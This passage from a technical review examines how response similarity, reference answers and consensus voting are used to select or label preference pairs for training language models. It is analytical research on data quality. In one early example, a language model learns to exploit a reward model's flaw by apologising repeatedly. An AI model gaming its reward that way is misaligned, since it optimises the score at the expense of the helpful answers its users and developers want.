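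### Hidden-state similarity and reward differences

The same paper compares similarity with reward directly. Huang and colleagues took 100 chosen and 100 rejected texts, each a prompt with its response, from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback. They averaged the hidden states that Llama-3-8B-Instruct computed for each text and compared these averages across all 19,900 pairs of texts. Pairs with the same label (both chosen or both rejected) were more similar on average than pairs with different labels, and the gap grew in deeper layers. For 300 of the pairs, they also compared similarity with the difference in scores from a separate reward model. More similar pairs tended to have smaller score differences, a negative correlation that the paper describes as strong.

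This is evidence that reward changes gradually across texts in general, but it is weak evidence about two responses to the same prompt. If each prompt contributes at most one chosen and one rejected text, no more than 100 of the 19,900 pairs share a prompt, so a sample of 300 would contain one or two. Two texts about Python may have similar hidden states and similar scores only because the reward model scores coding answers alike. Quality scores for different prompts also aren't comparable.

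The paper also compares responses to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues sorted these by hand into normal responses and ones that exploited a flaw in the reward model, eight of each per prompt. In one case, the reward model had learned to score apologies highly, so the language model had learned to keep apologising. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal responses, 0.67 among exploiting ones and 0.45 between the two groups. A severe drop in quality can therefore show up as distance, but the exploiting responses probably also had a recognisable style, which would by itself lower the similarity between the groups.

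The paper reports that a model's answers to a prompt grow more alike late in reinforcement learning, and that the reward model then often gives them nearly identical scores. This fits the inequality for close responses. But a labelling rule depends on how fast the quality gap grows with distance among ordinary responses to the same prompt, and none of these measurements establishes that.

### REAL on Reddit answers

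Zhang and colleagues tested the proposal by training three models with DPO: Phi-1.5 (1.3 billion parameters), Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B. The *REAL* paper compares four rules for picking the pair to label:

- Hard: take the most similar pair.
- Easy: take the least similar pair.
- Centroid: split the responses into two clusters with K-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, and take the response nearest the centre of each cluster.
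- Random: take any pair.

The first dataset, SHP2, consists of Reddit posts, with readers' comments as the responses. The labels came from votes on the comments, so the experiment simulated a labelling budget and needed no new raters. The researchers dropped pairs in which the better comment's score was less than 1.5 times the other's, which removed many of the least certain labels before they considered similarity. Most prompts had three responses left, and each rule produced about 11,000 training pairs.

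The table gives the average margin on test pairs after training. The margin here is the trained model's implicit reward for the chosen response minus its implicit reward for the rejected one.

| Model | Hard | Random | Easy | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.88 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 2.54 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.28 | 3.65 |

For all three models, labelling the most similar pair did clearly worse than labelling a random one, while labelling the least similar pair did only slightly better.

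The centroid rule did best. With three responses, it skips the most similar pair and chooses between the other two pairs more or less at random. This is because the best split into two clusters puts the two most similar responses together and leaves the third by itself. The rule pairs the third response with one of the two in the cluster. The cluster's centre is the midpoint between those two, so they are equally far from it and the choice between them is arbitrary.

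This suggests that avoiding near-duplicates matters more than finding the greatest distance. A rough calculation supports this. With three responses, the random rule is equally likely to choose the most similar, the middle or the least similar pair. If margins averaged out across this mixture, training on only the middle pairs would give Llama 2 a margin of 3 × 3.18 − 2.85 − 3.28 = 3.41, which is higher than the 3.28 for the least similar pairs. The same calculation gives 2.48 for Pythia, against 2.33 for the least similar pairs, and 1.54 for Phi-1.5, against 1.22. Margins probably don't average so neatly, and the published values have no error bars, but the estimated margin is higher for the middle pairs in all three models.

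A larger margin also doesn't guarantee better answers. The margin can grow because the model ranks more pairs correctly, or because it has moved further from its starting point on pairs it already ranked correctly. In the SHP2 run the paper plots, the test loss stayed above about 0.66, compared with 0.69 before training. A loss of 0.66 corresponds to a probability of about 52% for the recorded choice, so the models learned little about Reddit votes under any of the rules.

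Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 100 prompts. The centroid model won most often. The easy model, despite its good margin, lost most often, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the least similar pairs make the best data.

### REAL on HH-RLHF

The second dataset was HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Because it has only one pair per prompt, Zhang and colleagues sorted all the pairs by cosine similarity instead of choosing among pairs within a prompt. They trained one model on the more similar half, one on the less similar half and one on a random half. GPT-4 again judged each model's answers against those of the starting model.

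| Test set and model | Random half | Similar half | Dissimilar half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Phi-1.5 | 54% | 53% | 55% |
| Harmlessness, Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| Harmlessness, Llama 2 7B | 67% | 66% | 72% |
| Helpfulness, Phi-1.5 | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Helpfulness, Pythia-2.8B | 71% | 66% | 72% |
| Helpfulness, Llama 2 7B | 76% | 78% | 80% |

The dissimilar half has the highest win rate in every row. The 90% margin of error for each win rate is about 7 percentage points, ten times the 0.0074 printed in the paper. The printed figure would make nearly all of these differences meaningful. Each win rate comes from 100 prompts, so at 72% the standard error is √(0.72 × 0.28 / 100) = 0.045, and the 90% margin is 1.645 × 0.045 = 0.074. For the difference between two win rates, the margin is about 10 points if they are independent.

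The dissimilar half leads the random half by at most 5 points and by 3.5 points on average, about 1.3 standard errors. If selection made no difference and the six rows were independent, the dissimilar half would beat the random half in all six about once in 64 tries. But the rows aren't independent, since three models share each dataset. These results are weak evidence for a modest benefit. The judge would have needed to compare answers to more than 400 prompts to bring the 90% margin for a difference down to 5 points.

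The evidence that similar pairs do harm is even weaker. The similar half beat the random half in three rows and lost to it in three, and only one of the losses, for Pythia on helpfulness, was larger than one point.

Training on the half of the prompts with the most dissimilar responses also changes which questions the model is trained on. A request for dangerous instructions may draw one refusal and one compliant answer, which are far apart, while a simple factual question draws two similar answers. The HH-RLHF results therefore mix the effect of the questions with the effect of the distance between responses. The SHP2 results avoid this problem because every rule there labels one pair for each prompt.

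Zhang and colleagues explain the benefit by noting that when GPT-4 relabelled the pairs, it matched the recorded labels more often on dissimilar ones. With 200 pairs per subset and agreement near 65%, two subsets have to differ by about 8 points before the difference exceeds its 90% margin of error. The result fits the proposal's prediction, but the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the prompts. GPT-4 may find some questions easier to judge.

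The paper's best-known claim is that REAL saves 28% to 65% of the labelling work. The estimate comes from the training curves on HH-RLHF, which show how much sooner the model trained on dissimilar pairs reached the same margin as the one trained on random pairs. With about 21,000 training pairs, the saving would be roughly 6,000 to 14,000 labels. Because the comparison uses margins, it doesn't measure how many labels are needed to produce equally good answers. The range is best read as the labelling saved to reach a given margin on these datasets, with models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters.

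### The argument for labelling near-ties

In active learning, an algorithm uses the labels collected so far to choose what to label next. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* argues that it should choose pairs with small reward differences, because these are the most ambiguous and raters' answers about them are therefore the most informative.

The method describes each pair by a vector of features z and assumes that the quality gap is z·θ, where θ is unknown and the same for all pairs. A label on one pair therefore helps to estimate the gaps of others. The aim is to find out which response is better in every pair, with as few labels as possible. For each pair, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the gap and a confidence interval around it. It then requests a label for the pair with the largest value of

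(half-width of the interval) − |estimated gap|.

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 with a half-width of 1.5. Subtracting the gap from the half-width gives a value of −0.5. The whole interval lies above zero, so the better response is already clear. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a half-width of 0.6. Its value is 0.4, so it gets the next label. If we chose the pair with the widest interval instead, we would label the first pair, even though its better response is already clear.

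The paper works out how many labels this can save in an idealised case with d pairs that have no features in common. All but one of the pairs have a gap of 1, and the last has a small gap ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs d/ε² labels and the new rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for the widest-interval rule and 200 for the new one.

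These results conflict with REAL less than they seem to. The active learner can query the same pair again and fits one model to all the labels, so a single wrong label does limited damage. In REAL, each pair gets one label, and DPO trains on it as if it were correct. Zhang and colleagues recognise that similar responses might teach a model finer distinctions, but they expect more label errors on such pairs and conclude from their experiments that the errors outweigh the benefit.

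The theory also assumes that every pair has a gap greater than zero, so it covers near-ties but not exact ties. On an exact tie, no number of labels would settle which response is better, and the algorithm would keep returning to that pair. The paper also leaves open how gains in the reward model affect the language model that developers train with it.

Active learning theory gives a separate reason to prefer distant pairs. A Bradley-Terry label provides information about θ in proportion to p(1 − p)·zzᵀ, where p is the probability that the rater prefers the first response. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a tie and 0.045 at a quality gap of 3, so a predictable label provides about a fifth as much information. But zzᵀ grows with the square of the length of z. If z is the difference between two embeddings, doubling the distance quadruples the information, as long as the quality gap stays the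 same. By this reasoning, the ideal pair is far apart in features and nearly equal in quality. Distance can then be useful even if it doesn't predict the quality gap, provided that the training method can handle uncertain labels.

### Variety across prompts

A budget can also go to waste on prompts that are too much alike. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, present DOTA, a method that selects prompts before the model writes responses to them. It groups the prompts into clusters, tries a few from selected clusters, and has a reward model label a pair of responses for each. It then computes what the paper calls preference perplexity:

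PFP = log π(rejected) − log π(chosen),

where π is the probability under the model in training. If the rejected response has a log-probability of −80 and the chosen one −95, the PFP is 15, meaning that the model strongly favours the response that lost.

The method draws more of the next prompts from clusters with a high average PFP. Repeated draws from the same few clusters produce very similar pairs, so the method also gives a bonus to clusters it has rarely sampled. The paper reports accuracy comparable to training on all the prompts, with a third of the computation. A reward model supplied the labels, so the result doesn't show how much rating work people would be spared.

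DOTA's main argument is against selecting pairs by reward margin, but it also applies to distance. A pair with an obvious winner teaches the model little if the model already prefers the winner. PFP, by contrast, is high when a label is wrong and the model correctly favours the response marked as rejected, so the method may end up selecting more prompts with bad labels. A long chosen response also raises PFP. The derivation uses PFP as a proxy for the size of the training gradient, although a quantity's value does not determine how steeply it changes.

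### Ties and disagreement between raters

How much a label is worth depends on how often it is wrong, and repeated labels give an estimate of that. For two independent labels, each wrong with probability e,

agreement = (1 − e)² + e², and e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 68% means an error rate of 20%. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeat rates of 73.9% for strong preferences and 58.6% for slight ones, which correspond to error rates of about 15% and 29%. Labels for slight preferences are therefore wrong about twice as often, though the same people gave both labels, so they probably repeated some of their errors.

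The formula assumes that every pair has a better response. If some pairs are ties and raters have to choose anyway, they will agree on half of those by chance. Agreement of 68% could come from a 20% error rate on every pair, or from a dataset in which 64% of pairs are ties and raters are never wrong about the rest. A third label on each pair wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three labels would agree 52% of the time in both. Letting raters mark a pair as too close to call is much cheaper than collecting more labels.

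*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) modifies DPO to treat each label as a mixture of three possibilities: correct, reversed or tied. The weight of each possibility depends on how much more the model being trained prefers the chosen response than the reference model does. The more a pair looks like a tie, the more the loss discourages a strong preference for either response.

Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose responses had equal scores. Their method beat ordinary DPO by 8.3 points with no added ties and by 18.5 points with 30%. This suggests that arbitrary labels on tied pairs harm ordinary DPO, as one would expect, because its loss learns from any difference between two responses. On the original data, reversed labels mattered more. Removing the method's handling of ties lowered its average win rate against DPO by 1.4 points, while removing its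 handling of reversed labels lowered it by 7.4. These ablations used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and a reward model as judge.

The tie weights only loosely follow human opinion. On MultiPref, a dataset that records disagreement between raters, the average weight was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous labels, 0.090 for pairs on which raters disagreed, and 0.100 for pairs that most raters called a tie. The averages are in the right order, but the differences are so small that a developer who wants to know which pairs are ties would learn more by asking the raters.

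### How to set a threshold

Because cutoffs don't transfer well between encoders or prompts, a developer has to estimate one from a sample of their own pairs:

1. Sample prompts at random, and pick pairs that cover the whole range of distances.
2. Have two raters label every pair independently, with the responses in opposite orders. Require a choice, but let raters mark the pair as too close to call.
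3. Sort the pairs by distance and divide them into groups of equal size.
4. Calculate the agreement in each group and convert it into an error rate.

The table illustrates this with invented agreement rates for 1,000 pairs in four groups of 250. The last column gives the approximate value of a label compared with one that is never wrong. On average, a label with error rate e pushes in the right direction with strength 1 − 2e, and averaging out the noise takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. The relative value is therefore (1 − 2e)², which equals 2 × agreement − 1.

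| Distance between responses | Agreement | Error rate | 90% range for the error rate | Relative value of a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | 56% | 33% | 26–44% | 0.12 |
| Second quarter | 63% | 25% | 20–30% | 0.26 |
| Third quarter | 68% | 20% | 16–24% | 0.36 |
| Farthest quarter | 69% | 19% | 16–23% | 0.38 |

In this example, the developer should avoid the closest quarter of pairs, where a label is worth only a third as much as in the third quarter. The gain from choosing pairs in the farthest quarter instead of the third is too small to measure. "Far enough" is the distance at which the error rate stops falling, which here is somewhere near the median. If the error rate doesn't fall with distance, the developer should go back to choosing pairs at random.

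Choosing better pairs works better than collecting more labels per pair. In the closest quarter of pairs, a majority vote of three raters would lower the error rate from 33% to 25%. A single label in the second quarter has the same error rate and would cost the developer a third as much. Repeated labels make more sense when no other pair is available, or when the model needs to learn the fine distinction in a close pair.

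The groups can differ in their prompts as well as in their distances, as the halves of HH-RLHF did. A developer can avoid this by collecting two labels each for the closest and the farthest pair from every sampled prompt, then comparing how often the labels agree on the close pairs and on the far ones. With 200 prompts, this takes 800 labels and detects a difference of about 8 points. The developer can also use the labels as training data, which offsets some of the cost.

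An upper limit on distance may also be necessary when there are many responses per prompt. Suppose 2% of samples are broken, for example cut off or in the wrong language. The chance of at least one broken response is 6% among three samples and 28% among sixteen. A broken response is often far from all the others, so the easy rule will tend to pick it. Raters will agree about the pair, but the model is probably already more likely to produce the intact response. Clustering doesn't necessarily help, because K-means can give an extreme response its own cluster. This problem would rarely have come up in REAL's experiments, which used three or four responses per prompt. Removing broken responses first, or choosing at random among all pairs beyond the threshold, reduces the risk.

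Estimating the error rate from rater agreement fails if raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer responses. The estimated error rate can then fall with distance even if the true rate doesn't. To check, the developer can add pairs in which one response is verifiably better, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and count the actual errors at each distance. For open-ended prompts, the developer can compare the raters' labels with a smaller set of careful expert labels, as long as the experts don't share the raters' bias.

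## Letting similarity to a reference or to other samples decide the label

Some methods use similarity instead of raters to choose the better of two responses. They compare both responses with a reference answer or with the model's other samples for the same prompt, and prefer the closer one. The labels are useful only if the better response tends to be closer.

### Nearness to a reference answer

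The simplest rule chooses whichever response is nearer to a reference answer z. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the same idea to train agents to reach a goal. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form:

R(s, g) = −d(φ(s), ψ(g)),

where s is the agent's current state, g is the goal, and φ and ψ map both to a common space. The simpler alternative is a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, which gives the agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. Text poses the same difficulty. A sampled answer to an open-ended prompt almost never matches a reference word for word, but a distance can still rank all the samples.

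The rule relies on the reference covering the good answers, so that a response gets worse as it moves away from the reference. This fails for the boiling-water answers. With A as the reference, BLEU ranks the wrong temperature above the correct paraphrase, so the rule labels the wrong answer as chosen. A second reference worded like the paraphrase would correct the label, because BLEU counts a phrase as a match if it occurs in any reference.

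A serious error can also produce a tiny margin. For edit distance, and any other measure that obeys the triangle inequality,

|d(a, z) − d(b, z)| ≤ d(a, b).

If two responses differ in one word, their word-level edit distances to any reference differ by at most one. A developer who keeps only pairs with large margins would discard the pair, no matter how important that word is.

### BLEU compared with reward models

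*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on 889 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. The dataset has no reference answers, so the researchers had other language models write them.

| Rule for picking the better response | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
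| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model. Each rate has a 90% margin of error of about 2.4 points, so BLEU with five references is close to the reward models and probably a little worse.

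This result is surprisingly good for a measure that can't distinguish a wrong number from a paraphrase. This is probably because the responses in an Arena pair come from different models and differ in many ways at once. For example, one prompt was a request for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The response with the higher BLEU score had the same language headings as the reference and the same figure of 6.1 billion, while the other response gave a wrong figure. Many pairs are also easy to label, since always picking the longer response matches users' preferences 65% of the time.

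The choice of reference matters at least as much as the choice of formula. With references from the smallest model, BLEU did worse than the length rule. Agreement tended to fall as the mismatch in length between references and responses grew (correlation −0.78). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look very different.

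Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the training signal for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses per prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely. GRPO needs a score for every response instead of a labelled pair, but the same test applies to the score. The table shows the average over four instruction-following benchmarks, graded by a judge model.

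| Starting model | Before | Imitating the references | BLEU reward | Reward model | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 | – |

On both Qwen models, BLEU came close to the reward model and beat plain imitation of the same references. The random reward result shows that not just any reward would have helped.

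The human check is weaker. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of outputs and rated the BLEU-trained model better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the other 47.5%, so if more than 5% of that annotator's ratings were ties, they preferred the reward-model version more often than the BLEU-trained one.

Developers can also combine similarity with other signals. *EAPO* (2026) trains on open-ended questions using a weighted sum of four scores as the reward: correct format, ROUGE-L overlap with a reference, a neural model's estimate of relevance to the reference, and a judge model's rating of the reasoning. The reward therefore depends less on exact wording. But the judge also receives the reference, so a flawed reference can distort three of the four scores.

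### HSCR: ranking the wrong answers

A developer with a trusted reference can use it as the chosen response and rank the rejected responses by their similarity to it. *HSCR* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that answer questions about medical images such as X-rays.

The method first produces wrong answers. It hides 70% of the image from the model and finds the words whose predicted scores change most, since these depend most on the image. It then replaces those words with ones that have little connection to the image, which yields several fluent but wrong versions of the answer. It sorts these by similarity to the correct answer and keeps three whose similarity scores differ by at least 0.1. For example, from candidates scoring 0.92, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.60, it could keep those at 0.92, 0.78 and 0.60.

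Each question then gives six comparisons. Three rank the correct answer above a wrong one, and three rank a more similar wrong answer above a less similar one. Similarity decides the order only in the comparisons between wrong answers. The researchers trained on 2,000 examples and tested each kind of comparison separately. The table shows the average gain across the six scores they report on three sets of medical questions. The starting model averaged 42.9 on those scores.

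| Comparisons used in training | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer over wrong answers | 1.0 |
| More similar wrong answer over less similar one | 2.0 |
| Both | 4.0 |

The comparisons labelled by similarity helped more than the ones with a known correct answer. However, the setup is unusually favourable to similarity labels because every wrong answer is an altered copy of the correct one. Most differences are therefore errors, and similarity roughly measures how much of the answer is damaged, whereas ordinary samples also differ in harmless wording. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of ranking the wrong answers by similarity, which would take another run with them ranked at random.

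### Minimum Bayes risk: the other samples as references

If there is no reference answer, a developer can treat each of the model's own samples as a possible one. This idea comes from minimum Bayes risk decoding, which translation researchers use to pick one translation from many. For N samples, the score of response a is

S(a) = (1/(N − 1)) · Σ u(a, y),

where the sum runs over the other samples y, and u(a, y) measures how similar a is to y. If the ideal answer were a random draw from the model, S(a) would estimate how similar a is to it. The method therefore assumes that the model's samples lie around the good answers.

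In *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned these scores into preference pairs. They sampled 8 to 32 translations per sentence from BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. Their u was BLEURT, a learned metric that rates a translation against a reference. They ranked the translations by score, formed pairs and trained with DPO.

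On Chinese-to-English news, the training raised the BLEURT score of a translation-tuned version of the model from 60.3 to 63.9. Without the training, the same model scored 63.4 by choosing among 32 samples for every test sentence, which takes far more computation. BLEURT was also used to label the training data, so COMET, a separate metric, is the better check. The COMET score rose from 77.0 to 78.7.

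The paired translations had to differ clearly in score. With 32 samples, pairing the best translation with the worst gave a BLEURT of 63.9. Pairing each translation with the next one in the ranking gave 60.4, practically no gain, even though it produced 31 pairs per sentence instead of one. Neighbours in the ranking have nearly equal scores, so many of their labels are probably wrong.

The metric can also improve while the translations get worse. When Yang and colleagues lowered β to 0.1, which lets DPO move the model further from its starting point, the model started to repeat itself. BLEURT reached 64.5, but COMET fell to 71.3 and BLEU dropped from 16.4 to 9.9.

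### Majority voting on checkable answers

For problems with a short final answer, u can be 1 if two responses give the same answer and 0 otherwise. Responses with the most common answer then get the highest score, which is majority voting.

In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sampled eight solutions per mathematics problem, then paired a chosen solution that had the most common answer with a rejected one that had the least common. They dropped problems where the most common answer appeared in less than half the samples, and weighted each remaining pair by the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the number of samples. If three answers appear five, two and one times, the pair has a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

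On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, training on labels chosen by voting raised the accuracy of Llama-3 8B from 41.2% to 63.9% in two rounds. Training on labels from a reward model gave 50.1%, although the reward model had itself been trained on GSM8K problems. Labels based on the true answers gave 64.3%, only 0.4 points more than voting.

According to the paper, a model's mistakes are often random, so wrong solutions rarely agree. The correct answer wins if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If 40% of samples are right and the wrong answers get 10% each, the right answer nearly always wins with enough samples. But if 45% of samples share one wrong answer, that answer beats the 40% that are right, and drawing more samples makes this more certain.

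### Semantic voting

Translations and summaries rarely match exactly, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, replace the exact match with cosine similarity. (This is a different team from the one that developed HSCR.) Their method has four steps:

1. Sample 64 responses to each prompt and embed them with a small sentence encoder.
2. Group the embeddings into clusters and keep only the largest cluster.
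3. Score each remaining response by its average similarity to the others.
4. Take the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and train with DPO.

If all embeddings have length 1, the similarities between response a and the other samples add up to N·e(a)·ē − 1, where e(a) is the embedding of a and ē is the average embedding of all N samples. Ranking by average similarity is therefore the same as ranking by e(a)·ē. In effect, the average embedding is the reference, and the chosen response is the most typical one in the features the encoder represents.

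Jiang and colleagues tested six models on translation into English and on summarisation. They compared semantic voting with self-judging, in which the model rates its own responses, and with entropy minimisation, which prefers the responses the model is most confident in. The table shows the BLEU scores they report, averaged across German, French, Russian and Spanish.

| Model | Before | Semantic voting | Self-judging | Entropy minimisation |
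|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 18.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 20.0 | 19.3 | 13.4 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 22.3 | 16.4 | 10.9 |

Semantic voting improved every model, while each of the other methods made some of them much worse. But the gain was small for Llama 8B, the best translator at the start, and its summaries barely changed either (ROUGE-L for news rose from 20.68 to 20.72). The paper says semantic voting beat the starting model in every setting, but its results include a small drop for Llama 3B on medical summaries, from 27.77 to 27.67.

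In the most convincing test, training on pairs with the labels swapped nearly always made the model worse than it had been before training, so the direction of the labels carried information. Even so, the method may mostly teach weak models to avoid their stranger outputs rather than identify excellent answers. That would explain why the strongest translator gained so little.

The details also mattered most for weak models. Llama 1B did worse without the clustering step, while Qwen 1.5B did about as well or slightly better. With a different encoder, Llama 1B's average BLEU fell to 3.5, no better than before training. Results were less stable when Jiang and colleagues used the scores directly as rewards in GRPO. They attribute this to the many wrong comparisons in a full ranking, which the best-against-worst pairs mostly avoid.

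### Consensus on general instructions

Consensus suits translation because good translations of a sentence share its meaning and many of its words. It is harder to use with general instructions. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) had five Llama models write 30 responses to each prompt and compared ways of selecting one. The table shows the average change in win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for length, relative to each model's single most predictable answer.

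| How the response was selected | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Longest response | −3.5 |
| Highest average embedding similarity | −1.4 |
| Highest average ROUGE | +1.3 |
| Highest average BERTScore | +1.5 |
| Judge model scores each response alone | +1.7 |
| Judge model scores each response against all the others | +3.6 |

Selecting responses by embedding similarity, the measure behind semantic voting, did worse than no selection. Wu and colleagues suggest that embeddings miss fine differences between similar responses, and note that this rule tended to pick longer ones. The best method also relies on consensus, but it has a judge model read the prompt and rate each response using another sample as the reference. This rating is much closer to a judgement of quality than a distance is, but the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of samples.

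### How a shared error reverses the label

The French sentence "Il pleut des cordes" means that it is raining heavily, but word for word it says that it is raining ropes. Suppose three of four samples translate it literally, with small variations, and have a similarity of 0.9 to one another. The fourth translates it correctly and has a similarity of 0.7 to each of the others. The scores are

literal translation: (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7)/3 = 0.83,

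correct translation: (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3 = 0.70.

The rule labels a literal translation as chosen and the correct one as rejected. Keeping only pairs with a large margin wouldn't help, because this pair has the largest margin in the set.

Correct answers can lose even when they are in the majority. If m wrong samples have a similarity of w to one another, c correct samples have a similarity of s to one another, and the similarity between the two groups is x, the correct ones score higher only if

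(c − 1)·s + m·x > (m − 1)·w + c·x.

The table keeps w = 0.9 and x = 0.7.

| Wrong samples | Correct samples | Similarity among correct samples | Score of wrong | Score of correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | – | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

If four samples are correct and three are wrong, similarity to the other samples favors the correct ones when both groups are worded equally uniformly, but the wrong ones when the correct samples vary more. This is a real risk in translation, because there are fewer ways to word a literal mistranslation than a natural translation.

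Keeping only the largest cluster would fix the four-against-three case if the clustering separated right from wrong translations. With three literal translations against one correct one, it would remove the correct one. The label would no longer be reversed, but the model would learn to prefer one literal translation to another.

*CoRE* (2026) notes that in majority voting, a wrong majority does less harm when the other errors are scattered. Suppose that three of eight solutions share a wrong answer, one is correct, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. A reward for matching the majority favours three wrong solutions but correctly penalises four. In preference pairs, the rejected solution would come from the five with a single vote, so a wrong solution would be preferred to the correct one only one time in five.

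Samples from different models are less likely to share a mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that agreed either with a consensus of other models or with the model's own majority. Training on the consensus raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 0.8 points over three benchmarks, while training on its own majority lowered it by 0.5. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 5.6 and 5.3 points. The advantage of using other models' votes was therefore modest, at 1.3 points for the smaller model and 0.3 for the larger. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using a program to correct the vote when the answer can be checked that way, which deals with shared errors more directly.

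### Many good answers, and better answers that are rare

Both kinds of similarity label assume that good answers resemble each other, but for much of what people ask, good answers can differ. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Malaysian participants saw three responses to a prompt and could accept as many as they liked. They accepted more than one in 225 of 315 judgements. For 23 of 107 prompts, at least two responses had unanimous approval. On such prompts, a method that always labels one response as chosen and another as rejected can record a preference that none of the participants had.

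Averaging similarity over different good answers can also favour a vague one. Suppose five of ten samples recommend one solution, four recommend another, and the last says that either could work. Two responses have a similarity of 0.85 if they recommend the same solution and 0.6 if they recommend different ones, while the noncommittal response has a similarity of 0.8 to each of the others. Its average similarity is therefore 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the responses that recommend the more popular solution. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) avoids this by finding the largest cluster first and then taking its most central response. Here, that would select one of the five that agree.

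Clustering doesn't help when the best answer is rare. If one of sixteen responses to a medical question mentions a dangerous drug interaction that the others miss, that difference will probably lower its average similarity to them. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection to majority voting, which discards every minority answer regardless of its quality. A good reference would help because it could mention the interaction even if most samples don't.

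References have done less harm on creative tasks than one might expect. Chang and colleagues found that their BLEU-trained 7B model scored 66.7 on creative prompts, compared with 67.2 for the model trained with a reward model. But this benchmark scores each answer separately, so a model that wrote much the same good story every time could still score well.

### What happens over repeated rounds

Developers often repeat the procedure, using the trained model to generate the next set of samples, so agreement in one round leads to more agreement in the next. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, under idealised assumptions, that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

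This can happen quickly. Suppose that 40% of samples give a popular wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and the rest are spread across other answers. If matching the most common answer earns a reward of 1, and β = 1, then each round multiplies the odds of the popular answer by e, or about 2.7, according to the formula behind DPO.

| Round | Popular wrong answer | Right answer | Chance that 16 samples include the right answer |
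|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 96% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 76% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 43% |

After three rounds, even a perfect judge would often have no right answer to choose.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, observed this pattern in mathematics. They trained three models, each on its own majority votes, and tracked every problem. Results got worse on 21.6% of problems, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The share that got worse was highest for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the MATH-500 benchmark, at 53.8%, even though average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. On the problems this model ended up failing, the correct answer won the vote about 58% of the time at the start of training and almost never in the final third. For Qwen3-4B, which could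 already solve most of the problems, results got worse on only 0.8%.

The average score therefore hides much of the harm, so success over several rounds is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO on pairs labelled by their judge-based consensus, and the win rate of a 7B model rose from 5.2% to 8.9%. Typical answers improved, but the win rate doesn't measure whether the range of answers narrowed.

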